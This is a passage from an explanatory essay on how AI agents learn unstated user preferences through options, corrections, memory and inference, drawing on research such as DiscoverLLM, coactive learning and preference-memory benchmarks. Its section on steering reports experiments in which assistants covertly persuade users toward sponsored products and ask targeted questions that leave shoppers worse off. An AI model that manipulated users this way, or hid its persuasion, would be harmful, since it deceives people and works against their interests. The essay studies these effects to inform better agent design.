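Viappiani and colleagues recommend the method for people who don't know the field well and are making a low or medium financial commitment. They expect careful questioning to work better for very important decisions by people who understand their own preferences. Their method also needs a catalogue, such as a list of apartments with ten attributes each. An agent that writes a report or designs a web page has no catalogue and must invent the options itself.

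### How DiscoverLLM trains a model to offer options

In *DiscoverLLM*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) train language models to help with this kind of open-ended work. In their opening example, a user asks for a personal essay about a hard lesson. The draft feels wrong to her, but when the assistant asks what tone she wants, she can't say. The next draft is too emotional, and the one after is too distant. She realizes only after several more turns that she wants an essay emotionally restrained but still personally revealing.

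To train a model for such conversations, the researchers built a simulated user whose wishes become more specific as it sees possibilities. They store these wishes, which they call intents, in trees. A broad intent such as "includes an animal" branches into "includes a pet", which branches into "includes a cat". A language model builds the trees by listing the requirements that a finished story, article or drawing meets, and then making them more general step by step. The average piece has about 27 intents spread over five or six trees, for matters such as subject, tone and structure.

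At turn t, the simulated user has discovered a set of intents Iₜ, and she can state only these. The intents she could discover next are one level further down the tree:

R(Iₜ) = {v : parent(v) ∈ Iₜ, v ∉ Iₜ}

Here v is any intent in the tree. The assistant's reply unlocks an intent in R(Iₜ) if it includes a draft that satisfies the intent or a direct question about it. A user who knows only that she wants a poem about a pet can't answer "What type of pet?" But either a poem about a cat or the question "Should it be a cat?" unlocks the intent "includes a cat".

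People learn what they want partly by seeing what they don't want, so near misses also help the user discover an intent. For example, a poem about a dog adds 0.25 to a running total for "includes a cat". When the total passes a threshold that the program draws at random between 0 and 1, the intent moves from undiscovered to emerging, and later from emerging to discovered. The user can hint at an emerging intent but can't state it.

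DiscoverLLM's rules restrict questions less than CoPref's, under which a question can never unlock a preference that requires an example. The important difference in DiscoverLLM is between an open question and a concrete possibility, which the agent can phrase as a question.

The model's reward for each reply is the number of intents it unlocks, minus a penalty for length:

R = (|Iₜ₊₁| − |Iₜ|) − min(λ · max(0, n − τ), 1)

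Here n is the length of the reply in tokens (the word fragments that language models process), τ is the length allowed without penalty, and λ is the penalty for each token beyond that. In most of the training, τ was 250 and λ was 0.001, so a reply of 750 tokens that unlocks two intents earns 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. The penalty is never more than 1, so a reply that unlocks at least one intent never earns a negative reward, however long it is.

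Kim and colleagues trained two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, on simulated five-turn conversations. Models trained only to imitate the best conversations kept exploring, often for three turns in a row. Further training on pairs of better and worse replies taught them to switch between offering options and refining a single draft. Both are necessary, since refining a draft can also reveal a more specific preference.

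### Gains over a model trained to ask

The main comparison model was CollabLLM, a version of Llama trained mainly to ask clarifying questions. The table shows the percentage of intents each model unlocked, excluding intents that all or none of the models unlocked. The DiscoverLLM figures are for the version that went through both stages of training.

| Model | Creative writing | Technical writing | Drawing |
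|---|---|---|---|
| Llama with no extra training | 38.2 | 49.1 | 45.6 |
| CollabLLM | 37.3 | 45.8 | 43.0 |
| DiscoverLLM | 42.4 | 49.0 | 51.6 |

DiscoverLLM beat CollabLLM by three to nine points. CollabLLM did worse than ordinary Llama on all three tasks because the simulated users couldn't answer many of its questions. But DiscoverLLM was no better than ordinary Llama at technical writing. A draft of a news article first has to follow the conventions that news articles share, and DiscoverLLM wasted options by varying them.

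A model that discovers what a user wants may still fail to deliver it. In creative writing, DiscoverLLM's final pieces met 28.4% of the most specific requirements, compared with 28.0% for CollabLLM and 30.0% for ordinary Llama. DiscoverLLM did better in drawing, with 37.0% compared with 29.9% for CollabLLM and 32.5% for Llama. Kim and colleagues also tested the models on ten travel plans, a task not included in the training. One version of DiscoverLLM unlocked 63% of the intents and another 55%, compared with 58% for ordinary Llama and 49% for CollabLLM.

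One objection is that the simulated user's rules guarantee this result, because she can't answer open questions and a model trained to ask them has to lose. The researchers changed the language model that played the user and tripled the weight of near misses, and DiscoverLLM stayed ahead, but neither change let the user answer open questions. They also ran a more telling test with CollabLLM's own simulated user, who knows what she wants from the start. DiscoverLLM's documents were still closer to the text she had in mind, scoring 0.274 on a measure of overlap compared with CollabLLM's 0.214. Learning to offer options apparently did not make the model worse at serving users who already know what they want.

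The evidence from real people is weaker. Kim and colleagues had 75 people write a story, a poem or a personal essay with one of three assistants. The share who rated the interaction at least 8 out of 10 was 84% for DiscoverLLM, 80% for ordinary Qwen3, and 72% for Qwen3 prompted to help users discover what they want. If the groups were equal in size, the gap between 84% and 80% is one person. However, DiscoverLLM's users finished sooner and were satisfied earlier in the conversation. CollabLLM was not in the study, so nobody has shown that real people prefer DiscoverLLM to a model trained to ask.

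An agent that offers options badly can annoy people more than one that just does the task. The prompted model scored low, and although its users liked some of the ideas it gave them, they complained that it "wasted time" before starting and followed instructions poorly. Some of DiscoverLLM's users also found its options "overwhelming" or "a bit standardised".

### Anchoring and fixation

The main objection to showing options is that they may create the preferences they seem to reveal. The traveller who asks for a 70-minute connection after seeing one might have asked for 90 minutes if the agent had shown her that instead. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that an assistant has more influence over users who start with no direction. Their simulation can't test this objection, because the simulated user can discover only preferences already in its tree.

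Suggestions may have influenced what students were willing to pay in the housing studies. Students chose apartments that cost about 570 francs on average with suggestions and 532 without, a difference of 7%. Viappiani and colleagues take the higher rent as a sign that students were more satisfied. But when a user has asked only for the lowest price, the best match is the cheapest apartment, so every suggestion must cost more. Seeing these more expensive options could change the user's idea of a normal price. The accuracy results weigh against this explanation. After reading all 100 offers, students were more likely to stand by a choice they had made with suggestions, so the extra rent seems to have bought something they valued.

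Showing a single draft also risks what designers call *fixation*, where people keep improving the first idea and don't consider others. *Parallel Prototyping Leads to Better Design Results, More Divergence, and Increased Self-Efficacy* (Dow, Glassco and colleagues, 2010) reports a study of this with 33 people who designed web advertisements for a magazine. Everyone made five drafts and a final version, with the same amount of time and critique. One group received critique after each draft. The other made three drafts before receiving any, then two more, and then the final version.

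The group that worked in parallel produced more varied drafts and better advertisements. Their final ads got 445 clicks per million views online, compared with 398 for the other group's. Experts rated the parallel group's ads 24.4 out of 50 on average, and the other group's 21.7. One participant who had received critique after each draft said, "So I pretty much stuck with the same idea." *Comparing parallel and iterative prototyping strategies during engineering design* also reports more successful designs and wider exploration with parallel drafts of physical prototypes.

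In both studies people made the drafts themselves, and someone who only reads an agent's drafts may learn less from comparing them. But Dow and colleagues also cite an experiment by Tohidi and others that is closer to the agent's situation, because people judged designs made by somebody else. They held back harsh criticism when they saw one design and were franker when they saw several. A user who sees a single polished draft may likewise approve it out of politeness or because it looks finished.

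An agent can reduce both risks by showing two or three rough alternatives before completing any of them. The alternatives have to differ in ways that matter to the user, which is difficult for language models. Kim and colleagues found that when their models offered several options, these were often too similar to help. For flights, the agent can use a rule like the one above to choose options from real itineraries instead of having the model generate them.

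### Steering

An agent can also influence the user on purpose, for instance because a seller pays its developer. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports two experiments that tested this with 2,012 frequent e-book readers. Each participant chose a book to keep from a real catalogue, using either a search engine or a chat assistant running on one of five leading models. The researchers randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, so people choosing at random would pick one about 20% of the time.

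| How the system promoted sponsored books | Participants who chose one |
|---|---|
| Search engine ranked them near the top | 22.4% |
| Assistant showed them first, with their original descriptions | 26.8% |
| Assistant tried to persuade people to choose them | 61.2% |
| Assistant tried to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Assistant tried to persuade and to hide that it was doing so | 40.7% |

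What the assistant said about the options made a large difference, while their order made little. The warning and labels did not significantly reduce the effect. When there were no labels and the assistant tried to persuade people, only 22% reported noticing any bias.

Participants who faced persuasion from the assistant were also not significantly more likely than others to give up their books. When Salvi and colleagues offered everyone a dollar in exchange for their book, between 30% and 39% of each group kept it. The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and repeated the offer. The share who kept their book fell by only about five percentage points in the groups that had faced persuasion.

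Kim and colleagues also found that participants truly reversed a preference in only 4 of 75 conversations, for example by asking for free verse and later for rhyme. This suggests that people seldom accept an option in haste and take it back minutes later. But Salvi and colleagues' readers also mostly kept to their choices, even though many would have chosen a different book if the assistant hadn't pushed one. So a user's lasting satisfaction with an option is poor evidence that she wanted it before she saw it.

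Most of these readers preferred a dollar to the book, so few can have felt strongly about their choice. A traveller who has disliked an airport for years would probably be harder to persuade. The results also suggest that the agent can guard against swaying the user by giving the same plain facts about every option and leaving out the sales talk. For the Hamburg trip, those facts would be the fare, airport, connection time and arrival time.

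Even an agent with no sponsor may pass on a seller's influence. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) describes an earlier experiment, ABxLab, in which changes to prices, ratings, product order and short promotional messages on shopping pages caused large and predictable shifts in what AI agents chose. A seller could use such changes to get a product onto the agent's shortlist before the user sees any options.

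Asking questions instead of showing options would not remove the danger, because questions can steer users too. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) reports a test with 40 simulated shopping cases. The agent chose the sponsored product in 40% of cases after neutral questions and in 70% after questions targeted to favour the sponsor. The targeted questions left the simulated shopper worse off in 12 cases and better off in none. A user who answers such questions sees only the final recommendation, whereas a user who sees several options with their prices can at least notice if the recommended one is a bad deal.

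## The case for acting first and taking corrections

Questions and options take up the user's time even when the agent's first guess would have been right. An agent that acts first needs the user's attention only when something is wrong. If nine out of ten bookings would have suited the Hamburg traveller anyway, an agent that always asks makes her answer ten questions to prevent one mistake. That is worthwhile when mistakes are serious. But if she can cancel for free in a minute, a mistake may be only five times as bad for her as a question, and the agent should then act whenever its chance of guessing wrong is below 20%.

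A finished result also shows the user more than a list of options does. A shortlist of flights gives the details the agent expected to matter, such as the fare, airport and times. A completed booking also shows the baggage allowance, seats and number of tickets, any of which may reveal a constraint. *GoEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) argues that people find it much easier to judge what an agent's action did than to check the action beforehand, for example by reading the agent's code.

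Corrections also expose mistakes that the agent doesn't suspect. Agents in AM-BENCH seldom asked about constraints that hadn't been revealed to them. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) found a similar problem when users' preferences changed. Agents that could ask before acting did much better on their first interaction with a user. But after the change, agents that could only ask beforehand rarely did so, because their outdated memories made the request look clear. Agents that received feedback after acting replaced their old beliefs, however confident they had been in them.

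Agents may not get most tasks right the first time. In PersonaCUABench, agents met fewer than half of the requirements in the rewritten requests. Acting first therefore suits routine tasks that the agent has done for the same user before, if the user notices the agent's mistakes and the agent learns from the user's corrections.

### Coactive learning

Shivaswamy and Joachims (2012), in *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning*, describe mathematically how an agent can learn this way. Each round t has four steps:

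1. The agent receives a task xₜ, such as a trip to book.
2. It describes each possible result y by a list of numbers φ(xₜ, y), called features, and multiplies each feature by a weight. The sum is the result's score, and the agent presents the result yₜ with the highest score.
3. The user returns a result ȳₜ that she likes better. It doesn't have to be the best one.
4. The agent changes its weights w by the difference in features between the two results:

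wₜ₊₁ = wₜ + φ(xₜ, ȳₜ) − φ(xₜ, yₜ)

Suppose the agent describes itineraries by fare in hundreds of francs, duration in hours, and whether the traveller changes planes at Frankfurt (1 for yes, 0 for no). The algorithm starts every weight at zero, but after earlier trips this agent's weights are −1 for fare, −1 for duration and 0 for Frankfurt. The agent chooses between two itineraries from the earlier example, A through Frankfurt and C through Munich. The durations are invented.

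| Itinerary | Fare | Duration | Frankfurt | Score before correction | Score after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.4 | 3.0 | 1 | −5.4 | −3.7 |
| C | 2.9 | 3.5 | 0 | −6.4 | −3.2 |

The agent books A, and the traveller changes the booking to C. The difference in features, C minus A, is (0.5, 0.5, −1). Adding this to the old weights gives −0.5 for fare, −0.5 for duration and −1 for Frankfurt. C now scores higher than A, so the agent would book C next time.

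The correction also halved the weights on fare and duration, because C costs more and takes longer. The traveller never said she cares less about money. Her switch doesn't show which difference caused it, so the update adjusts every feature that differs. Later corrections may undo the side effects. For example, if she next swaps a booking for a cheaper one, the weight on fare moves back.

Shivaswamy and Joachims prove a limit on how much the user loses while the agent learns. They define regret as the value to her of the best possible result minus the value of the one the agent presented. Its average over T rounds satisfies

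REG_T ≤ (1 / αT) · Σₜ ξₜ + 2R‖w\*‖ / (α√T)

Here α, a number between 0 and 1, measures how helpful her corrections are. If α is 0.5, each correction should close at least half the gap between the agent's result and the best one, and ξₜ is the shortfall when a correction closes less. R is the maximum length of a feature vector, and ‖w\*‖ is the length of the weight vector that describes her true preferences.

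If her corrections never fall short, the first term is zero. The second term halves each time the number of rounds quadruples, and no algorithm can guarantee a faster rate in general. If she keeps making mistakes at the same rate, the first term doesn't shrink. The guarantee is useful for a consultant who flies every week, but of very little use for a traveller's first booking.

The model depends on users whose corrections are usually improvements. Shivaswamy and Joachims checked this with data from 16 students who had each used Google to answer ten questions. They treated a student's clicks as a correction by moving the clicked results to the top of the list. According to rankings by five human assessors, the new list was better than the original for about 60% of queries and worse for about 10%. In most of the remaining cases, the student had clicked only the top result or nothing at all.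 The corrections stayed accurate when the researchers had reversed Google's first ten results. But a click takes almost no effort, whereas rebooking a flight may be enough trouble that the traveller puts up with a poor result, which the agent would then mistake for a good one.

### When the agent doesn't represent the constraint

The guarantee also assumes that the features include everything the user cares about, but in the example above they omit the length of the connection. Suppose the traveller has nothing against Frankfurt and switched to C only because it gave her 70 minutes to change planes instead of 40. The agent would infer from the switch that she dislikes Frankfurt and doesn't much mind paying.

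For her next trip, the agent finds two itineraries. One goes through Frankfurt, costs 200 francs and takes 3.8 hours, with a 90-minute connection. The other goes through Munich, costs 320 francs and takes 2.9 hours, with a 35-minute connection. With its old weights, the agent would have scored them −5.8 and −6.1 and booked the Frankfurt trip, which suits her. With the new weights, the scores are −3.9 and −3.05, so it books the Munich trip. Because of her correction, she pays 120 francs more and gets a shorter connection than the one she had already rejected.

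*Coactive Critiquing* (Teso, Dragone and Passerini, 2016) addresses this problem by having the agent ask the user, after some corrections, why her version is better. The agent turns her reason into a new feature with a weight of zero, then applies the same update as before. If the traveller says the connection was too short, the agent can add a feature that is 1 for connections under an hour and 0 for longer ones. This feature is 1 for A and 0 for C, so its weight becomes −1. The Munich trip now scores −4.05, so the agent books the Frankfurt trip, which scores −3.9.

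To limit the number of questions, the agent asks for a reason only when no set of weights on its current features could explain all the corrections so far. Under this rule, the agent can wait too long to ask. A dislike of Frankfurt would explain the first correction, so the agent would not have asked why. If it then booked the short connection in Munich and she switched to Frankfurt, it still wouldn't ask, because someone who enjoyed long journeys would have made both changes. An agent with common sense would ask after the first correction, when she could give the reason in a few words.

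Missing features add a term to the guarantee. Let ηₜ be the part of the improvement in round t that comes from features the agent doesn't have. The bound then becomes

REG_T ≤ (1 / αT) · Σₜ (ξₜ + ηₜ) + 2R‖w\*‖ / (α√T)

If a feature that regularly matters stays missing, ηₜ need not shrink, and more corrections alone may never teach the agent what she wants.

Teso and colleagues tested their method on simulated users who planned ten-stage trips around Trentino in northern Italy. The agent began with 25 features for the time spent in each town and on each activity, and could learn up to 92 more, such as total cost and travel time. From about round 50, it did as well as ordinary coactive learning with 60% of the features available from the start. It had learned only about 20 features by then, compared with about 75 for the other method. Few people would correct 50 holiday plans to train an agent,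 so the result mainly shows that a few well-chosen reasons can replace a long list of features.

### Physical corrections to robots

The same problem arises when people correct robots by pushing them. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a robot arm carrying a cup to a table. The robot can represent only preferences about the cup's height above the table. A person twists the arm to keep the cup upright, which also changes its height a little. The robot wrongly infers that she cares about the height and starts to move erratically.

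Their solution is for the robot to estimate whether its features can explain the push at all. It calculates the gentlest push that would have produced the same change in the features it knows. If the person pushed much harder than that, she was probably trying to change something else. The robot then updates its weights θ by

θ_new = θ − a · p · (Φ_corrected − Φ_planned)

where Φ is the list of features of a path, a sets the size of the step, and p is the probability that the robot's features explain the correction. The minus sign is there because these weights measure costs. When p is 1, the robot learns from the difference in features much as in coactive learning. When p is 0, it learns nothing.

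Twelve people tested the method on four tasks. In two, they corrected a feature the robot already represented, and the new method did about as well as one that learned from every push. In the other two, the robot had no feature for what they wanted to change. The new method brought the robot significantly closer to the desired behaviour in those tasks, and participants reported less unintended learning. The robot avoided learning something false, but it still didn't learn to hold the cup upright.

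The method can fail when two features change together. Bobu and colleagues asked people to guide the arm so that the cup stayed away from their bodies, but the robot did not represent distance from the body. Some of the paths also avoided a laptop, which the robot did represent, and it inferred with high confidence from one of these paths that the person wanted to protect the laptop. The traveller's switch to Munich would mislead an agent in the same way.

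A language model can understand "the connection was too short" without anyone programming that idea, because it isn't limited to a short, fixed list of features. But Bobu and colleagues warn that the more an agent can represent, the more likely it is to find some explanation for any correction, including a wrong one. An agent built on a language model is therefore more likely to choose a plausible wrong explanation than to lack the right one.

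### Learning from edits

Users constantly correct writing and coding assistants by editing their output. *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (2024) proposed that an agent infer the preference behind an edit and use it in later drafts. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues point out in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) that people make these edits because they need the result, so developers get them without paying annotators.

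A user's edit to a draft can give an agent three training signals. The edited text is an example to imitate, the two versions together show which one the user prefers, and the amount of editing measures how bad the draft was. Imitation can mislead the agent if the user fixes only the worst sentence of a mediocre email. Comparing the two versions is safer here because it only requires the edit to be an improvement. Misra and colleagues trained separate models on these signals, then used the amount of editing in new tasks to decide which model to rely on. The combination did better than any single signal in two domains with simulated users.

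All three methods treat an unedited draft as a good one. If a user leaves a mistake in because they were in a hurry or didn't notice it, the agent learns to repeat it.

### Undo, staged commitment and limits on damage

Acting first is tolerable only if the agent can reverse its mistakes or keep them small. Patil and colleagues (2024) proposed safeguards of both kinds, using the example of an assistant that sends a sensitive email to the wrong person. They proposed that software for running agents should offer an undo wherever possible, for instance by keeping a copy of each email before the agent deletes it. Where undo is impossible, the user should be able to limit the damage in advance by restricting what the agent may do. She might let it read her email but not send any, or order a pizza but not access her bank account.

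They also suggested grouping actions between checkpoints, so that the agent can reverse a whole group if one step fails. An agent can go further and leave the steps it can't reverse until the end, which is called *staged commitment*. For the Hamburg trip, it could fill in the passenger details, hold the seats and draft the calendar entry, then show the traveller everything before it pays. She sees a nearly finished result and can still refuse it without paying anything, so acting first is then almost the same as showing her a single option.

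If the airline doesn't hold seats, the agent can buy a refundable ticket instead. The agent in the earlier example had a 20% chance of buying a ticket that the traveller would refuse. On a non-refundable fare of 240 francs, the expected loss is 48 francs, so a fully refundable ticket is worth up to 48 francs extra. That is a lot to pay for information the agent could get by asking one question about Frankfurt. A refundable ticket makes more sense when the uncertainty is about the connection time, which the agent can't resolve by asking.

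Recent systems build in ways to undo an agent's work. According to *POLAR* (2026), SagaLLM plans a compensating action for each step and runs these actions in reverse order if something fails. Another system, STRATUS, records its actions and uses a separate agent to reverse them. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores both the agent's context and its environment to an earlier checkpoint, but keeps information from the failed attempt so that the agent doesn't repeat it. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) similarly separates the state to restore from the lessons to keep.

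These methods work best inside software that the agent controls. *Revisable by Design* (2026) notes that an agent can always discard its own recent context but can only partly reverse its effects on the world. It suggests classifying a task's actions by reversibility beforehand, so that the agent would know when it can safely act first. *ChronoMem* (2026) lets users undo what an agent has memorized, but explicitly excludes effects on other companies' services. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on agents with lasting memory, found rollback of any kind in only 27 of them, and methods for reversing outside effects, such as payments or deletions, in even fewer.

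Even a successful cancellation may not restore the earlier situation. The traveller gets her money back, but by then somebody else may have bought the last cheap seat through Munich.

### Whether a correction improves the next task

A correction takes less effort per task if the user has to make it only once. *After the Fix* (2026) distinguishes between repairing the current result and improving the next, different one, and an agent can repair the current result without improving the next.

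There is good evidence that agents can carry some of what they learn into later sessions. In *MultiSessionCollab* (Mehri, Kargupta and colleagues, 2026), 100 simulated users solved problems with an agent over 20 sessions. Each user had three preferences about how the agent should help, such as giving several options before a decision. When the agent ran on Llama 3.3 70B without memory, users had to enforce their preferences an average of 2.98 times per session. When it wrote itself notes after each session, this fell to 1.96, and the share of problems solved rose from 42% to 46%. Most of the reduction in corrections came in the first five sessions.

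Mehri and colleagues also studied 19 people over three sessions. By the third session, coding conversations took a median of 6 turns when the agent had memory and 10 when it didn't. The participants enforced preferences adopted for the study, which may be easier to state consistently than their own. They found the memory less helpful when the sessions mixed writing, mathematics and coding, and said repeating a preference still worked better than relying on the agent to remember it.

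An agent can learn even when the user never spells out a correction. *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents* (Hao, Mehri and colleagues, 2026) used the same benchmark to test an agent that treats words like "redo" in the user's next message as a bad sign and "thanks" as a good one. The agent uses these signals to decide which remembered preferences to bring up. It solved about as many problems as an agent that wrote notes, but needed less effort from users.

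An agent that remembers a correction may still not follow it. *TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) collected corrections from two months of one programmer's work with coding agents, then tested whether six models followed the same preferences in 19 new tasks.

| What the agent received | Preference checks passed |
|---|---|
| Only the new task | 31.6% |
| Corrections retrieved by Mem0, a memory system | 42.5% |
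| All the user's rules | 55.0% |
| Only the relevant rules | 54.0% |
| Relevant rules with explicit tests of the agent's work | 70.1% |

Agents sometimes repeated a rule in their plans and then broke it, so finding the right rule was only part of the problem. Testing the work against the rule helped more than removing irrelevant rules. TellOnce turns each lasting correction into a rule with a scope and exceptions, and adds an automatic check where it can. In a travel-planning test with simulated users, GPT-5.6 Sol broke a preference in 56.2% of its answers without memory, 47.5% with Mem0, 15.6% with PGMem (a competing memory system) and 12.6% with TellOnce. On a second benchmark, TellOnce reduced the same model's rate from 100% to 39.2%, so users would still have to repeat many corrections.

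An agent can also obey a correction too widely. In a shopping example from *Beyond Static Evaluation* (2025), an agent remembered that a user cared about performance and recommended storage drives when she wanted a tidy-looking desk setup. *The Memory Trap* (2026) distinguishes two ways this happens. Let sc(H) be the situations in which the agent's experience H justifies a preference, and sc(m) the situations that its written note m covers. The note is too broad if it covers a situation that the experience doesn't justify:

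sc(m) \ sc(H) ≠ ∅

Suppose the traveller rejects a 40-minute connection because she has a meeting. If the agent writes "avoid connections under an hour", the note is too broad, and following it may make her pay extra on a holiday when a missed connection would hardly matter. If the agent writes "avoid connections under an hour before meetings" but applies that to the holiday, the note is fine and the agent has misapplied it.

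*Why Bother Me Again?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents apply preferences only in the context where they belong. Four simulated users each worked with an agent through 99 sessions over four simulated months, and some wanted different kinds of help at work and at home. An agent that kept its notes in a single file chose the right setting 59.2% of the time, compared with 49.6% without memory. But when a user's settings differed between work and home, it got both right in only 14.4% of cases, compared with 21.8% without memory. In 26.9% of these cases, it carried the setting from one context into the other. For example, one user asked in a personal session to deal with one task at a time, and the agent recorded this as a general rule and followed it at work.

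Storing the user's exact words avoids notes that are too broad, but the agent has to find the right words later. In the same experiment, an agent that stored raw messages and searched them did no better than one without memory. When told the correct setting directly, agents selected it almost every time, so the problem was mainly with memory.

One remedy is to ask about scope immediately after a correction, with a question such as "Is that for every trip, or only when you have a meeting?" The traveller can answer better than she could before the booking, because she has just formed the preference and has the itinerary in front of her. But if she is annoyed, she may say "every trip" and regret it when she sees the fares for her holiday.

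## The case for inferring the constraint or choosing a safe default

Asking questions, showing options and taking corrections all need the user's attention. The argument for inference is that much of what users leave out is already on record, so an agent can often work without interrupting them. The Hamburg traveller's past bookings may show that she pays extra to avoid Frankfurt, and her calendar may show that she keeps an hour free before every client meeting. An agent that interprets this evidence correctly avoids the mistake without asking her anything.

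Inference can also help when the user hasn't yet formed a preference. The traveller can't say what connection time she wants, but a friend who has travelled with her could probably predict how she will react to a 40-minute connection. An agent that knows her habits might make the same prediction. If it knows too little to predict her reaction, it can choose a default that will do little harm whatever she turns out to want.

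### Inference from history and stored profiles

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents*, describe how personalized agents usually work. The agent collects data about the user, condenses them into a profile, and consults the profile whenever it chooses an action. Some data predate the task, such as old bookings, and some come from the task itself, such as the user's reaction to a draft. Preferences that users state outright are informative but scarce, so agents often have to infer the rest from behaviour.

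Bayes' rule shows how quickly past behaviour can add up. In the earlier example, the agent gave a 20% chance that the traveller refuses to change planes at Frankfurt. That figure could come from similar people, if one in five customers like her refuses. Suppose the agent now finds three trips on which she flew through Munich although a cheaper flight through Frankfurt was available. Someone who refuses Frankfurt would always do this. Someone who doesn't mind Frankfurt might do it 30% of the time for other reasons. The probability that she refuses Frankfurt is then

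0.2 × 1³ / (0.2 × 1³ + 0.8 × 0.3³) = 0.90

The calculation assumes that the three choices are independent. If her employer's booking tool hid the Frankfurt flights, that one fact explains all three bookings, and they are not evidence of what she likes. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) argues more generally that people have false beliefs and biases, so a few observed choices often fail to identify a single set of preferences. Its method estimates a person's preferences, beliefs and biases together, and keeps several explanations when the choices fit more than one. An agent could likewise consider whether the booking tool explains the choices, and check which flights it displayed.

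### How well agents infer preferences from records

*APeB* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could infer which product a real shopper bought. It used 5,648 shopping sessions from a platform that combines videos, livestreams and a shop. In each session, the user searched at least twice, looked at ten or more products or videos, and bought something within half an hour of the first search. The models received one of the user's searches, the user's records from the previous 60 days, and the products viewed during the session, about 14 on average, from which they had to choose. Some received the user's first, vague search, such as "campus ootd" (outfit of the day), and others the last, precise one, such as "oversized long-sleeve".

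| What GPT-5.2 received | Cases where its first choice was the product bought |
|---|---|
| Vague search, no history | 23.8% |
| Vague search, 60 records | 25.6% |
| Precise search, no history | 33.4% |
| Precise search, 60 records | 37.4% |

The 60 records improved the vague search by 1.8 percentage points, while the user's better-chosen words improved it by 9.6. History also helped more when the search was precise, so it seems to work better as a supplement to what the user says than as a replacement.

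The records probably contain more information than the language models extracted. UniSAR, a conventional recommendation model that the researchers trained on past searches and orders, improved from 14.1% to 25.9% on vague searches when it had the user's history, though it started from a lower base. Having a model first rewrite the vague search using the history also helped a little, with a best result of 26.9%.

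GPT-5.2 found the right product 95.9% of the time when the alternatives were random products instead of ones the user had considered. It could identify roughly what the user was looking for, but not which of several similar products the user would choose. That choice often depends on an unstated constraint.

The test may be harder than many of the tasks agents do, because Yang and colleagues selected sessions where people browsed a lot before buying. Many of these users may have formed their preferences while browsing, in which case nothing in the previous 60 days could have revealed them. The platform's rankings and stock also influenced what people bought. An agent that reorders someone's usual coffee should do much better.

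An agent can also have the right information and fail to use it. *Know It, Act on It* (Feng, Ma and Chersoni, 2026) tested 16 systems on 1,000 preferences of 50 simulated users. In the conversation histories, users stated a preference outright, mentioned it in passing (for example, in an email they wanted polished), or showed it through their behaviour. For each preference, the researchers asked the agent about it directly, with questions such as "Do I have any seasonal allergies?", and separately gave the agent a task where it mattered, such as planning a spring picnic.

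Claude 4.6 Sonnet, the best system at acting on preferences, recalled 99.3% of the preferences users had stated outright, 80.4% of those shown through behaviour, and only 49.0% of those mentioned in passing. It acted on about two-thirds of the preferences it recalled. Across systems, agents were least likely to act on the health preferences they remembered, although ignoring an allergy does more harm than ignoring a taste in music.

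To find out why, Feng and colleagues studied 722 cases in which an agent using the memory system Mem0 recalled a preference but didn't act on it. Giving the agent the relevant conversation fixed 30.7% of them. Stating the preference in a plain sentence fixed another 53.0%, and 16.2% still failed. In most cases, then, the agent had trouble recognizing the preference in what the user had said.

Better memory systems can reduce these failures. With Gemini 3.5 Flash, *QUMem* (2026) reached 70.6% accuracy on a test of choosing the response that suits the user, compared with 63.3% for the strongest rival method. Its overall lead grew as the history got longer.

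The subject of the request also matters. In *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?*, Tsaknakis, Song and colleagues (2025) let four small models question a simulated user for up to ten turns. When the user had three hidden preferences, all the models satisfied them in about 90% of medical cases but in only 20% to 50% of shopping cases. This suggests that patients' preferences are easier to anticipate than shoppers', though it doesn't measure inference alone because the models could ask questions. CoShop, the benchmark built on CoPref, also tests whether access to purchase history helps.

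### Inference from the present state of the world

An agent with no records can still look at how the user has arranged things. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) points out that a robot usually starts work in a place that people have already arranged to suit themselves. In the paper's example, Alice asks a robot to go to a purple door and forgets to say that it shouldn't break the vase in the middle of the room. Alice has been walking around this room for some time, and the vase is intact. If someone who didn't care about the vase would walk into it on half of her trips, it would have only a 1 in 32 chance of surviving five trips. The robot can therefore infer that Alice cares about the vase.

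Their algorithm considers different sets of values θ that Alice might have. For each set, it adds up the probabilities of all the histories that could have led to the present state s₀:

p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(history | θ), over all histories that end in s₀

It assumes that Alice usually, but not always, does what serves her values. The algorithm then finds the θ that makes the present state most probable and combines it with the values in her instruction:

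θ_final = θ_Alice + λ · θ_spec

Here λ is the weight on the instruction.

Shah and colleagues tested the algorithm in small simulated worlds. The robot avoided the vase and a moving toy train. It also picked apples without being told to, because Alice had already put two in a basket. In another test, the robot had to use up a battery to keep the train running. Two rival methods, which discourage a robot from changing its surroundings, failed the harder version of this task because they treated the loss of the battery as damage.

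The algorithm failed when the vase stood far from any route Alice would have taken. She had never had a chance to break it, so the robot inferred nothing from finding it intact and walked into it. The robot did avoid the vase when it was unsure where Alice had started, because it then considered routes that would have taken her past it.

The same reasoning could help an agent when a user says "clean up my desktop". If she has kept a folder through five earlier clear-outs, she probably wants to keep it now. A folder she created yesterday is like the faraway vase. She has had no occasion to delete it, so its presence isn't evidence that she values it, but the agent has no reason to assume she wants it gone either.

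Real environments are harder than these worlds, where the researchers supplied the relevant features and the robot knew the effect of every action. Inferred values also tend to favour leaving things as they are, while an instruction usually requires a change, and adding the two together is a crude way to settle the conflict. Shah and colleagues suggest that the robot might instead tell Alice about the conflict and ask her what to do. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) later treated the state of the world as one of several kinds of implicit choice, so an agent can interpret it within the same framework as a person's rewards and punishments.

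### A cautious choice without inference

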